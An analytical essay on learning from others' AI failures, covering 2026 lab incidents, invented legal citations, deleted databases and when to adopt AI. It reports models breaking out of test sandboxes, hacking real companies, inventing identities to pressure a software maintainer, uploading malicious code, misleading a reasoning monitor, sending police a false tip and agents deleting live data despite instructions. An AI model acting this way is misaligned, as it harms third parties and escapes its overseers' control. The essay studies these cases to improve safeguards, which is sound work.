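Anthropic later acknowledged that it had generally reviewed only a sample of its test records. There were six such runs among 141,006, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had only about a 4 percent chance of including any of them. OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic the reason it needed to search all the records. Few cases of vicarious learning in AI are this well documented.

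The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. On July 28 its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, models took 19 unapproved actions aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, a model invented identities to pressure the volunteer in charge of a public software project into accepting malicious code. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

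The exercise started on July 25, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. That left AISI very little time to react, and Anthropic hadn't yet published its findings. But AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider giving models internet access as they became more capable.

The next disclosures concerned Irregular, a company that several laboratories pay to test their models. On August 4 OpenAI reported that one of its models had attacked a real website during a test there. On August 5 Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement to CNN, which the programmer Willison quoted on his blog. In September Google disclosed that its Gemini models had broken into three companies. In Kitson (2026), *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, a Google security executive says that Gemini had guessed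 passwords for websites "it thought were part of the test."

The laboratories differed in how much they disclosed about their searches. Anthropic gave the number of records it searched. OpenAI reported that an ongoing review had found a few more cases, in which its models used publicly exposed passwords or keys. AISI announced an audit of its past tests. Meta's statement was short. Two days later, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter questioning the company's safeguards. Mann's article *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said the model had also changed the victim's internal systems. Meta had not confirmed this or released a full report by August 10.

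None of these organizations announced a search that found nothing. Such an announcement would be useful only if it included details of the search, because a search can miss incidents, as Anthropic's did in July. In August, while collecting records for an outside investigator, Anthropic noticed that the July search had left out some of the tests with internet access. Those tests contained a fourth incident, from January. A laboratory whose only incident was like that one could have run the same search and honestly reported that it found no incidents. After discovering the gap, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

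A laboratory's silence about its lapses is even less informative. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about the problem in late July. Google was the last of the four to disclose it. In August an outsider might have guessed that Google's tests were safer than its competitors' because it was one of the only laboratories that hadn't disclosed a lapse, as Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*.

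### Different failures and a shared contractor

Robinson (2026), who writes about technology for lawyers, argued in August that the disclosures were not the same accident happening repeatedly, though they came close enough together to look that way, because different controls had failed. He also lists a case in which the testing firm Frontier Security found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had looked up the answers to a test on a website instead of working them out. The testers had left the site available so that the model could install software, so it hadn't escaped from anything.

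Each of these conditions needs its own remedy:

| Case | What allowed it | A remedy for that condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | An unknown flaw in a test meant to be sealed | Several barriers, so that one flaw isn't enough |
| The tests at Irregular | An internet connection left open by mistake | A check of every connection before each test |
| AISI's exercise | Intended internet access, with few limits and no live monitoring | Narrower access, explicit limits and live monitoring |
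| Kimi K3 | A permitted website that held the answers | Blocking any site that holds the answers |

A laboratory that read only about OpenAI's failure might have fixed the faulty software but still had an open connection at its contractor. If it had read only about Anthropic's, it might have checked that its own tests were sealed and considered itself safe, even though OpenAI's tests had been sealed too.

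One mistake by the contractor, Irregular, could affect every customer. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers made up a company name for an exercise without realizing that it matched a real web address. Most models stayed inside the simulation, but a few from different laboratories targeted the real site. The disclosures by four well-known laboratories therefore partly reflected one badly chosen name and one set of open connections, so they weren't four independent signs that models were escaping.

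Irregular was also in a better position than any single customer to see the pattern, as Babcock & Wilcox had been with its sticking valves. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. A laboratory with 5,000 runs might well have seen none. But Irregular didn't notice the pattern until a customer searched its own records.

The news then spread quickly through the contractor. Anthropic told Irregular on July 27, and Irregular told OpenAI on July 29, the day before the public heard. But a private warning reaches only the contractor's customers, so a laboratory that had made the same mistake but used a different contractor would have had to wait for someone to publish.

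In their published accounts, Irregular traces the problem to a single exercise, whereas Anthropic says that each of its three July incidents came from a different one. If the name was the only problem, another testing company could check its own made-up names, but if several exercises had open connections, it would need to check all its exercises, whatever names they used.

### An explanation that changed

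In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models' behavior. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and they repeatedly wrote that the systems they attacked were part of it. If that explanation is right, another laboratory could solve the problem by isolating its tests properly.

Anthropic withdrew part of this explanation on September 9. It had found that the models ignored or misread strong evidence that they were on the real internet, and were willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. It called these faults biased reasoning and recklessness, and wrote that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

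Some of the evidence came from experiments where researchers restarted a model partway through an incident and changed what it saw. Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious code to a public software library, and 15 real systems had run it. When the researchers made it clearer that the library was real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly continued, and it stopped only when they gave it unmistakable proof.

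In its July report, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because one model had realized that its target was real and stopped the attack. But when researchers reran the model from earlier points in another experiment, it usually continued. Anthropic now thinks the model may have stopped by luck. Dillon and Tinsley's volunteers made the same mistake when they gave a project manager credit for a near miss. Anthropic caught its mistake only because it could rerun the event.

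The harm required both the open connection and the models' behavior, so a laboratory could prevent a repeat by fixing either. But fixing only the connection wouldn't cover cases like AISI's exercise, where staff had given the models internet access on purpose. The behavior was also hard to remove. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic looked for a root cause in its training and couldn't identify a single one.

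Anthropic published its first explanation after nine days and the revision six weeks later. I think it was right to publish early, because other laboratories could start checking their connections at once. But people who acted on the July report also needed to read the September revision, and revisions rarely get as much attention as the original news.

### What the laboratories changed

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI shut down the unreleased model involved and tightened control of its research systems, which slowed its research somewhat. The plan in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes stronger network protections, regular security testing, more centralized incident response, and monitoring of the models' written reasoning. The Office of Representative Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) adds that OpenAI halted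 some internal work with a new model in August.

AISI decided to make staff justify giving a model internet access rather than allow access by default. It also began building live monitoring for its exercises and adding checks that each task can be solved as intended. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the model to conclude that the only solution lay outside the permitted area.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the most changes. The company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It built software that blocks a model's attempt to get out of a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow new rules:

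- Tests have no internet access unless there is a specific need for it, and somebody verifies this before each one.
- Testers first have the model try to escape, under close supervision.
- They confirm that the task can be solved.
- The instructions set limits ("You should not access the internet") instead of describing the setup ("You do not have internet access").
- Somebody or something monitors the run as it happens and can end it.

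The last two rules address mistakes in Anthropic's own incidents. But Anthropic also strengthened the sandbox, citing OpenAI's disclosure as a reason, although its own models had not broken out of a sealed sandbox. It also built tests that imitate other companies' incidents and ran its models through them.

The laboratories could still learn more from each other's results. OpenAI's plan relies partly on monitoring what models write as they reason. Anthropic tried such monitors on its own incidents and found that they would have missed the worst one, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to classify the attack as only a simulation. Anthropic's live blocking software caught the behavior reliably. OpenAI's plan has other layers, so this result doesn't make it a bad plan, but OpenAI should test whether its monitors are as easy to mislead.

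Meta and Google are harder to judge. When a company admits an incident and blames a contractor, other organizations learn that such an incident can happen, but not what to do about it.

### Visa applications and a false police tip

Anthropic published its next disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, on October 9, 2026. It lists several kinds of unwanted behavior, including exploiting simple software flaws, getting around restrictions on data and submitting real forms on websites. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

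In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it sent the Philadelphia police a tip claiming to have seen somebody who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions had forbidden the model to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, but had not mentioned forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The police still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable."

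Claude models also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department after the practice websites failed to load, according to Cross (2026) in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*. The department hadn't processed any of them.

The dates help show whether Anthropic had failed to learn. The police tip was from July 18, three days before OpenAI's disclosure, so no lesson from that summer could have prevented it. One of the visa applications was from May, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates the other 19 to August, after Anthropic had published its July report and while it was tightening its cybersecurity tests.

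In the visa tests, as in the July incidents, the model had a live internet connection and its practice target was unavailable. In two of the July incidents, Claude had searched the real internet after it couldn't reach its simulated target. In its rules of August 31, Anthropic warns that models often look for a workaround when a target is offline, but it wrote those rules for cybersecurity tests. Nobody was asking the models to hack anything in the visa tests, which may be why the lesson wasn't applied to those tests.

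Anthropic seems to have judged relevance by the subject of the test, as the home insurer would if it dismissed the Air Canada case. A search for "tests with a live connection and a target that might not load" would in principle have found the visa tests. But a large company runs many tests, and it is easier to name the right condition to search for afterward.

Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins, which is fair because they had little effect. In response, it turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. This restriction is much broader than the August rules. AISI had already decided in early August that internet access should require a justification, so a version of the broader lesson was public by then.

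### Whether the disclosures were publicity

Some people doubted that the laboratories were trying to help anyone learn. Out-Law, Pinsent Masons' legal news service, reported that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the new models' power. The suspicion has some basis. OpenAI called its incident "unprecedented," referred to "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities," and invited security teams to apply for access to its models. Anthropic's July report listed several ways its incidents compared well with OpenAI's.

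But OpenAI didn't choose when the breach became public. Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself and announced it the week before, without knowing whose model was responsible. Most of the later cases also did little to promote the models. Irregular wrote that the site its customers' models attacked lacked common protections and that most leading models could easily have exploited it. Anthropic later published evidence that its July account had described its models too favorably, and it also disclosed that Claude had sent police a false murder tip. After the October report, the White House told AI companies to notify anyone their models affect, according to Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026).

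The laboratories could have wanted publicity and still told the truth. For another company, it matters more whether a disclosure contains enough detail to act on. Anthropic's reports contain more than enough, and the company released the full record of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could study it. Meta's short statement contains too little, although it doesn't seem intended to attract publicity.

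A better reason for suspicion is that companies choose which incidents to describe. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* cites researchers who said that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten websites that OpenAI hadn't disclosed. The article also points out that few other developers could afford a search like Anthropic's. Smaller companies may disclose no incidents because they can't detect them.

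### Invented citations

AI labs have security teams and strong reasons to follow news about one another. Most organizations that deploy AI have neither, and two of their best-known types of failure have kept happening.

In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Newspapers around the world covered it. Other lawyers should have found this failure especially easy to learn from, because the cause was simple, any of them could see that it might happen to them, and they could avoid it by looking up each case before citing it.

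Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It grew from about 500 cases in early November 2025 to more than 1,200 by April 2026, an average of more than four a day.

Lawyers' use of AI was also rising, so the increase in known cases of invented citations doesn't prove that they learned nothing. In the American Bar Association's surveys, the share of lawyers using AI rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 30 percent in 2024. Suppose people file 10,000 documents written with AI in one year and 100,000 in a later year, and known cases of invented citations rise from 100 to 400. The number of cases quadruples, but the rate falls from 1 percent to 0.4 percent.

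Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented cases, so the number of known cases could rise even while the real number falls. In a hypothetical example, if they caught 100 cases in the first year, a tenth of the real total, and 400 in a later year, half of the real total, the real number would have fallen from 1,000 to 800. We can't tell from Charlotin's count whether the true rate rose or fell, because nobody knows how many filings people write with AI.

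The people in the database also had very different chances to learn from earlier cases. Many were representing themselves, and they may never have heard of *Mata* and have nobody to warn them. New users arrive every month, so the same failure can keep occurring in a profession even if nobody makes the same mistake twice.

Individual cases are better evidence of where the learning stops. Sullivan & Cromwell, the large law firm that filed an AI-assisted motion with errors in 2026, told the judge that its rules required lawyers to check AI's work and that they hadn't followed them. The firm had therefore understood the problem, accepted that it applied and written a rule, but the checking still wasn't done. People often skip checks when a filing is urgent, so a firm could block every filing until the check is complete, for example by requiring somebody outside the team to open each cited case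 first.

Other lawyers may have wrongly concluded from *Mata* that the mistake was using a general chatbot, and bought a product made for legal research instead. Such products may invent fewer cases, but one of them, Westlaw CoCounsel, reportedly produced false quotations. A lawyer who trusts the new product enough to stop checking its output could end up worse off than before.

### Deleted data

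In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted his live database even though he had told it not to change anything. Replit's chief executive apologized publicly and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

This was a good remedy because it didn't depend on Replit's customers remembering anything, but it protected only them. In April 2026 the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, reported that a different company's coding agent had deleted his live database within seconds. The agent had found an access key that allowed deletion, and the backups were stored with the data, so they were deleted too.

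The two cases involved different agents and hosting arrangements, so a search by product would not have connected them. In both, an agent had permission to delete live data and nobody had to approve the deletion. A company can check in an afternoon whether this is true of its own agent. It should also find out whether the same command could delete the backups, which it might not think to check if it knew only about the Replit case.

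It is hard to say how often this happens because, unlike courts, which publish their decisions, a company that deletes its own data and quietly restores it has no reason to tell anyone. Most public cases come from founders who were angry enough to write about them.

The two failures differ in how far a product change can prevent them, which may matter more than the counts. A vendor can build a barrier against deletion into its product so that even careless customers have it, but it can't make a lawyer read the cases. A deployer that wants to learn from a failure should therefore ask first whether somebody can change the product or the permissions, and rely on people's memory only where nobody can.

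### Showing past incidents to designers

People who design AI products could avoid some failures if they saw earlier ones while still making decisions. Researchers have tried several ways of showing them these failures.

Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023) had students explore the AI Incident Database in class and found that this gave them a stronger sense of how large and serious AI's harms could be. The result is encouraging, but students would probably say this right after spending a class reading about harms.

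Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) built *Farsight*, a tool that works alongside the software people use to write instructions for a language model. As someone describes what the model should do, Farsight shows news reports of incidents involving something similar. It also uses a language model to suggest who might use the product, whom it might affect and how it might harm them. Someone designing a tool to translate medical advice, for instance, might see a report about a dangerous mistranslation while still writing the instructions.

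The researchers tested the tool with 42 people who build AI prototypes. Participants found it more useful than existing guides. More importantly, after using the tool, they were better at identifying possible harms without it, which suggests that they had learned something and weren't just copying its suggestions.

The study can't show how much of the benefit came from the incidents, because participants also saw the language model's suggestions. It also measured whether people could think of harms soon after using the tool, and a designer who can do that may still launch the product unchanged. In terms of the six steps, Farsight helps people find failures and judge them relevant, but nobody has shown that it changes what they build or that they remember the lesson a year later.

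Rao and colleagues (2025) tested a later tool, *RiskRAG*, on a task closer to a real decision. The tool draws on about 450,000 documents describing AI models and 600 real incidents to report a particular model's risks and ways to reduce them. The researchers asked 115 developers, designers and media workers to choose a model for a given purpose, and the reports led them to choose more carefully. Again, the exercise was short, and participants didn't have to deal with the consequences of their choice or justify a safer model's higher cost to a manager.

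A company could run a more demanding trial by giving half of its product teams a report of a relevant incident, and the other half the same report with a specific instruction, such as "remove the agent's permission to delete live data." Three months later, someone who doesn't know which teams got the instruction could check what permissions the agents have. The railroads learned more from recommendations than from analyses, so I expect the second group to do better. If neither group has changed anything, the company will have learned with little effort that sending incident reports isn't enough.

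## Deciding whether to adopt now or wait

A company that lets others adopt a technology first may learn from their failures, but it goes without the technology's benefits while it waits. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends mostly on how much the company would lose by delaying and how likely it is to get a useful warning.

Suppose the home insurer is now considering an AI system that would approve small claims without an employee. To compare adopting it now with waiting, its managers need five numbers:

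- *p* is the chance that the system will work for the insurer.
- *G* is the gain if it works.
- *L* is the loss if it doesn't.
- *c* is the part of the gain that the insurer gives up by waiting.
- *q* is the chance that, if the system would fail at the insurer, a failure elsewhere becomes known and the insurer acts on it in time.

An insurer that acts on a warning drops the system, and so neither gains nor loses. The possible results are:

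| | The system works | The system doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | *G* | −*L* |
| Wait | *G* − *c* | 0 with a warning, −*L* without one |

Weighting each result by its chance gives the average value of each choice:

adopting now = *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

waiting = *p*(*G* − *c*) − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*L*

The two lines differ in only two ways. Waiting costs the insurer *c* whenever the system would have worked, which comes to *pc* on average. It saves *L* whenever the system would have failed and a warning arrives in time, which comes to *q*(1 − *p*)*L* on average. So waiting is better when

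*q*(1 − *p*)*L* > *pc*.

Suppose the managers estimate the chance of success at 0.6, the gain at 10, the loss at 8 and the cost of waiting at 2, in units of $100,000. Adopting now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8, or $280,000. Waiting costs 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average, and would save 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 on average if a warning were certain to arrive. The insurer should therefore wait only if *q* is above 1.2 ÷ 3.2 = 0.375.

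If the loss from waiting is 4 instead of 2, the threshold doubles to 0.75. If the loss is 6, waiting is never better than adopting now. Even if a warning were certain to arrive, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, compared with 2.8 for adopting now.

The rule depends on how much the insurer would lose by delaying, and doesn't include the total gain, *G*. A manager who opposes waiting because the system will be worth millions is using the wrong number, since the insurer will still get most of those millions if it adopts a year later.

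The decision depends heavily on the size of the loss. If the insurer can try the system on a few claims and switch it off cheaply, *L* might be only 2. The threshold would then be 1.5, so the insurer should start now. If a failure would cost 40, the threshold falls to 0.075, and waiting easily beats adopting now. But waiting beats never adopting, which is worth 0, only if *q* is above 0.7. With a loss this large and poor information about other companies' failures, the insurer should not adopt the system at all.

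The managers only need to judge whether *q* is above or below the threshold. They could list failures of similar systems from the past two years and count how many their staff heard about and acted on within a period as long as the planned wait. This will overestimate *q*, because the list can't include failures that stayed secret.

### What the rule takes for granted

The most important assumption is that a failure elsewhere predicts a failure at the insurer. Some possible failures of the claims system come from faults in the product, which other customers will run into too. Others depend on the insurer's own records, staff and customers, so watching other companies won't reveal them. If half of the risk is of the second kind, *q* can't rise above 0.5, however well the insurer follows the news. That is below the threshold of 0.75 for a waiting cost of 4, so the insurer should stop waiting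 for other companies and test the system on its own old claims.

The rule also leaves out false alarms. Another insurer's system might fail for a reason that doesn't apply here, and the managers might drop a system that would have worked. If *f* is the chance of this mistake when the system would in fact work, waiting is better only when

*q*(1 − *p*)*L* > *p*[*c* + *f*(*G* − *c*)].

When *c* is 2, a false-alarm rate of 10 percent raises the threshold for *q* from 0.375 to 0.525. Above a rate of about 42 percent, waiting is never the better choice. A company that treats every bad headline as relevant may therefore do worse by waiting than one that ignores the headlines and adopts at once.

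Another simplification makes waiting look less valuable than it is. The rule treats a warning only as a reason to drop the system, but a good account of a failure can also show how to avoid it. Suppose a warning lets the insurer adopt the system safely after spending 3 on a safeguard. It would then gain 10 − 2 − 3 = 5 instead of nothing, and the threshold would fall to about 0.23. A late adopter therefore benefits more from a report that explains the cause of a failure than from one that only describes the damage.

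The length of the wait affects both sides, because a longer delay gives up more of the gain but allows more time for failures to come out. The insurer can compare several lengths:

| Length of wait | *c* | *q* | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 | 0.25 | 3.00 |
| 12 months | 2 | 0.45 | 3.04 |
| 24 months | 4 | 0.60 | 2.32 |

In this made-up case, waiting six months or a year is slightly better than adopting now, and waiting two years is clearly worse.

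### How many others have to go first

Somebody has to adopt early for a late adopter to learn anything. If *n* companies adopt before the insurer, and each would make a relevant failure public in time with chance *r*, then the chance that at least one does so is

*q* = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

This assumes that the insurer notices and acts on whatever becomes public. The chance *r* is often small because several conditions must all hold. If half of the early adopters would have the failure within a year, and a fifth of those would publish it, *r* is 0.1.

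| Chance that each early adopter makes the failure public | Early adopters for *q* above 0.375 | Early adopters for *q* above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 28 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 14 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 4 |

The formula treats the early adopters as independent, which they often aren't. If they all bought from one vendor whose contract forbids them to discuss faults, having more of them doesn't make a warning more likely. The insurer could ask whether the vendor's contract has such a clause before counting the vendor's customers as sources of warning.

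The table also shows the free-rider problem, because each company that waits leaves the others with one fewer to learn from. Suppose eight insurers all have the home insurer's original numbers, with *r* at 0.1. If five adopt now and three wait, none would gain by switching. Waiting is worth 2.91 to each of the three, slightly more than the 2.80 that each of the five gets from adopting. If one of the five waited instead, it would have only four adopters to learn from, and waiting would be worth 2.70 to it.

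But nothing determines which five go first, and each would rather be one of the three that wait. If all eight wait, no failures come to light, and each adopts after a delay without any failures to learn from, which is worth only 1.6.

### When everybody waits for everybody else

Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, worked out what happens when firms reason this way about each other. In their model, some firms privately discover an opportunity to invest. The more firms that have discovered one, the better the investment is likely to be, but a firm can't tell how many others have done so until those firms invest. No firm's profit depends on what the others do, so the only reason to wait is to learn from their decisions.

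Ohio State University's lecture notes on *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* illustrate the model with a technology that is equally likely to be good or bad. In a small example with invented numbers, two firms are each considering an investment that costs 0.6 and returns 1 if the technology is good and nothing if it is bad. A firm finds a promising use for the technology 70 percent of the time if it is good and 30 percent of the time if it is bad. A firm that has found one therefore puts the chance that the technology is good at 70 percent, and expects to make 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 by investing at once.

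Now suppose the firm waits, and the other firm is sure to invest if it has also found a promising use. There is a 58 percent chance that it has, and seeing it invest would raise the chance that the technology is good to about 84 percent. A firm that invests only after seeing the other do so would make 0.142 on average, or 0.128 if the delay costs it a tenth of the profit, so waiting looks better than investing at once.

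The other firm can do the same calculation, though, and if both always wait, neither learns anything. In the model's equilibrium, each firm with a promising use invests at once about 78 percent of the time and otherwise waits. At that rate, what a firm learns by watching the other just makes up for the delay, so waiting is worth 0.1, the same as investing immediately. Neither firm is better off for having the chance to learn from the other, and Ohio State University's notes show that this holds in the model whenever firms mix waiting with investing.

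The firms can also miss a good opportunity altogether. When both have found a promising use, both hold back about 5 percent of the time. Each then takes the other's inaction as a bad sign and never invests.

Chamley and Gale found that, beyond a certain point, a larger industry doesn't supply more early adopters, because additional firms only add to the number that delay. When there are very many firms, a quiet period ends in either a rush of investment or a collapse.

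The model's firms learn from one another's decisions to invest, whereas a late adopter of AI mainly wants to see how those decisions turn out. Results take longer to appear, so firms have even more reason to hold back. But real companies aren't identical, and one that can switch a system off cheaply, or that loses a lot by waiting, will go first without needing to be persuaded.

Competition can also keep firms from all waiting for one another to go first. In Thijssen, Huisman and Kort's *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare* (2003), the first of two firms to invest wins a larger market share, while the second learns from the first. The firms either race to invest first or try to outwait each other, depending on which advantage matters more. In Kirpalani and Madsen's *Strategic investment evaluation* (2023), two firms can also investigate a project before investing,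 so each can free-ride on the other's research as well. The firms do best in total when they behave differently. An industry could arrange this deliberately. Several insurers, for example, could share the cost of a trial at one of them in return for the full results.

### Farmers and their neighbors' seeds

Farmers in India faced a similar choice during the Green Revolution, when they could replace traditional seeds with new high-yielding varieties. Foster and Rosenzweig's *Learning by Doing and Learning from Others* (1995) used surveys that followed rural households over time and found that not knowing how to manage the new seeds was a major barrier to planting them. The seeds became more profitable as farmers gained experience, and also as their neighbors did.

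It is hard to tell from such data whether farmers learned from their neighbors or were just lucky, because good weather raises everybody's profits at once. Olken (2008), in *Technology Lecture 1*, a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a way to check. If neighbors' experience matters because it teaches farmers about the new seeds, it shouldn't help farmers who don't plant them. Once the researchers compared the same farmers over time, they found no benefit to farmers who didn't plant the new seeds.

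A farmer's own experience mattered much more than the neighbors'. In the study's model, every trial reduces a farmer's uncertainty about the right way to use the seeds, but farmers see their neighbors' trials less clearly than their own. They also learn less from each additional trial than from the one before.

Foster and Rosenzweig also found that farmers didn't fully take into account what their planting would teach the rest of the village. Farmers whose neighbors had more assets, and so were more likely to experiment, planted less of the new seed themselves, which the researchers interpreted as free-riding. According to Olken, Foster and Rosenzweig's simulations suggest that learning from neighbors slowed adoption but still raised profits overall. The benefits of shared knowledge may therefore outweigh the harm from some free-riding.

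Bad news seems to spread especially well among people who talk to each other. Timothy Conley and Christopher Udry asked pineapple growers in Ghana whom they discussed farming with and tracked their fertilizer use. Olken reports that growers changed how much they used in response to the results of the people they talked to, particularly bad results. Inexperienced growers responded most. Growers also paid more attention to people of similar wealth and to those with more experience.

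People don't necessarily learn from a trial just because they live near it. In fertilizer experiments in Kenya, researchers set up demonstrations on some farmers' plots and invited some of those farmers' contacts to the discussions. At first the invited contacts took up fertilizer about as much as the farmers with the demonstrations did, though the effect on them faded faster. Other neighbors showed no effect, and only 46 percent of farmers could say what their neighbors had planted. An insurer waiting to learn from a competitor's trial should check that somebody will tell it the results.

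These farmers mostly had to learn how to use a technology well, and the insurer will have to do the same with its claims system. Other companies can help it avoid the worst mistakes, but it will still need to find out which of its own claims the system handles badly. Waiting delays that work, and the managers should count the delay as part of *c*.

### Whether second movers do better

A second-mover advantage is the gain from acting after others, through lower costs, better products or knowledge of their mistakes. Most research on it is about companies that sell new products.

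Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, searched old books and magazines to find the first company to sell in each of 36 product categories, including sewing machines, disposable diapers and video games. They found that 47 percent of these pioneers had failed, meaning they had stopped selling in the category under their original brand. They also looked at early leaders, the companies with the largest market share when a category began to grow. Only 8 percent of early leaders had failed. Early leaders had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years in categories that began after World War II.

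The difference between 47 and 8 percent is weaker evidence for waiting than it appears, because it doesn't compare early companies with late ones. An early leader is, by definition, a company that had already succeeded, so the 8 percent figure excludes companies that entered just as late and sold very little. Denrell warned that leaving out the failures makes a choice look safer than it is.

The pioneers' failure rate is better evidence, because Golder and Tellis searched for companies that had disappeared. Earlier studies had relied on databases of surviving businesses. In one such database, 52 percent of the businesses called themselves pioneers, and pioneers had an average market share of nearly 30 percent. When Golder and Tellis included failed companies, the average was 10 percent. But their study didn't measure profits, and a company that failed after ten profitable years may have been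 right to go first.

In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery listed four advantages of entering late. A late entrant can free-ride on the pioneer's investments and act after the uncertainty has cleared. It may also use newer technology or exploit the pioneer's slowness to change. The last two don't require studying anyone's mistakes, so a late entrant's success doesn't prove that it learned from the pioneer.

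Their later chapter, *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), concludes that pioneers often have larger market shares, but that the evidence on profit and survival is mixed. One study they cite found that pioneers were more profitable for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. Followers also face costs. Another study they cite found that copying a patented product cost imitators about 65 percent of what the original innovator had spent.

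Lieberman and Montgomery think an established company facing a fundamentally new kind of product is often best off as a fast follower, entering after the pioneer has shown that a market exists but before the pioneer has grown too strong. This takes absorptive capacity, so the company has to invest in research and build the necessary skills well before it enters. Startups usually lack the resources to catch up, so many of them are better off going first. In UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, Lieberman says that "on balance, first-movers don't do well," but also that following late is probably not a good goal.

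Fast technical progress tends to hurt pioneers. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* found that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often in product categories where later versions could be much better. Pioneers also struggle when they depend on something that isn't ready yet. Lieberman and Montgomery describe chip-equipment makers that were first with a new generation of machines but failed because other suppliers hadn't solved the problems with the materials those machines needed. The insurer could check whether its claims system depends on digital repair records that local builders don't yet keep.

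All this applies more directly to AI developers than to deployers. A developer that launches a new kind of product may win or lose a market, whereas the insurer only wants to process claims well. The Indian farmers are more like the insurer, since they too were deciding whether to use a product someone else had made.

Generative AI has reached mass adoption faster than the personal computer or the internet did, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). For a common use such as drafting letters, the insurer can therefore already learn from many early adopters, and waiting longer would teach it little. Far fewer companies may have let an AI system approve claims on its own. The *n* in the formula must therefore count only companies with a similar use, not all those that have bought AI.

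Comparisons of early and late AI adopters can go wrong in the same ways as the research on pioneers. Early adopters may have more money and better technical staff, so they might have done well whenever they started. Companies that tried AI and gave up may appear in a survey as never having adopted it. A fair comparison would follow all the companies that adopted in a given year, including those that later stopped using AI, and measure profit as well as use.

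### Falling prices

Waiting can also save a company money, even if the company learns nothing from it, because AI is getting cheaper very quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an Epoch AI article, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

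The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new. It drops 75-fold a year at first, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. A short wait may therefore save more at first than it would later.

Other estimates also show a fall, but its size varies. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a 5- to 10-fold fall a year and cites another study in which the rate was 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another.

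Falling prices are a reason to wait only if the system costs more than it is worth today, or if buying now would lock in the current price. If the insurer pays for each claim that the system handles, it can adopt now and still pay next year's price next year, just as a late adopter will.

Suppose having AI review a claim costs the insurer $5 but saves it only $1. If the price falls 13-fold a year, the review will be worth buying in about seven and a half months. At the slower rate of 4.7-fold a year, it will take a little over a year.

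A long fixed-price contract can leave the insurer overpaying as market prices fall. Three years at $100,000 a year costs $300,000. If the insurer instead paid a market price that started at the same level and fell 13-fold each year, the same use would cost about $108,000. The insurer may be able to get this saving without waiting, by asking for a one-year contract or a price that falls with the market.

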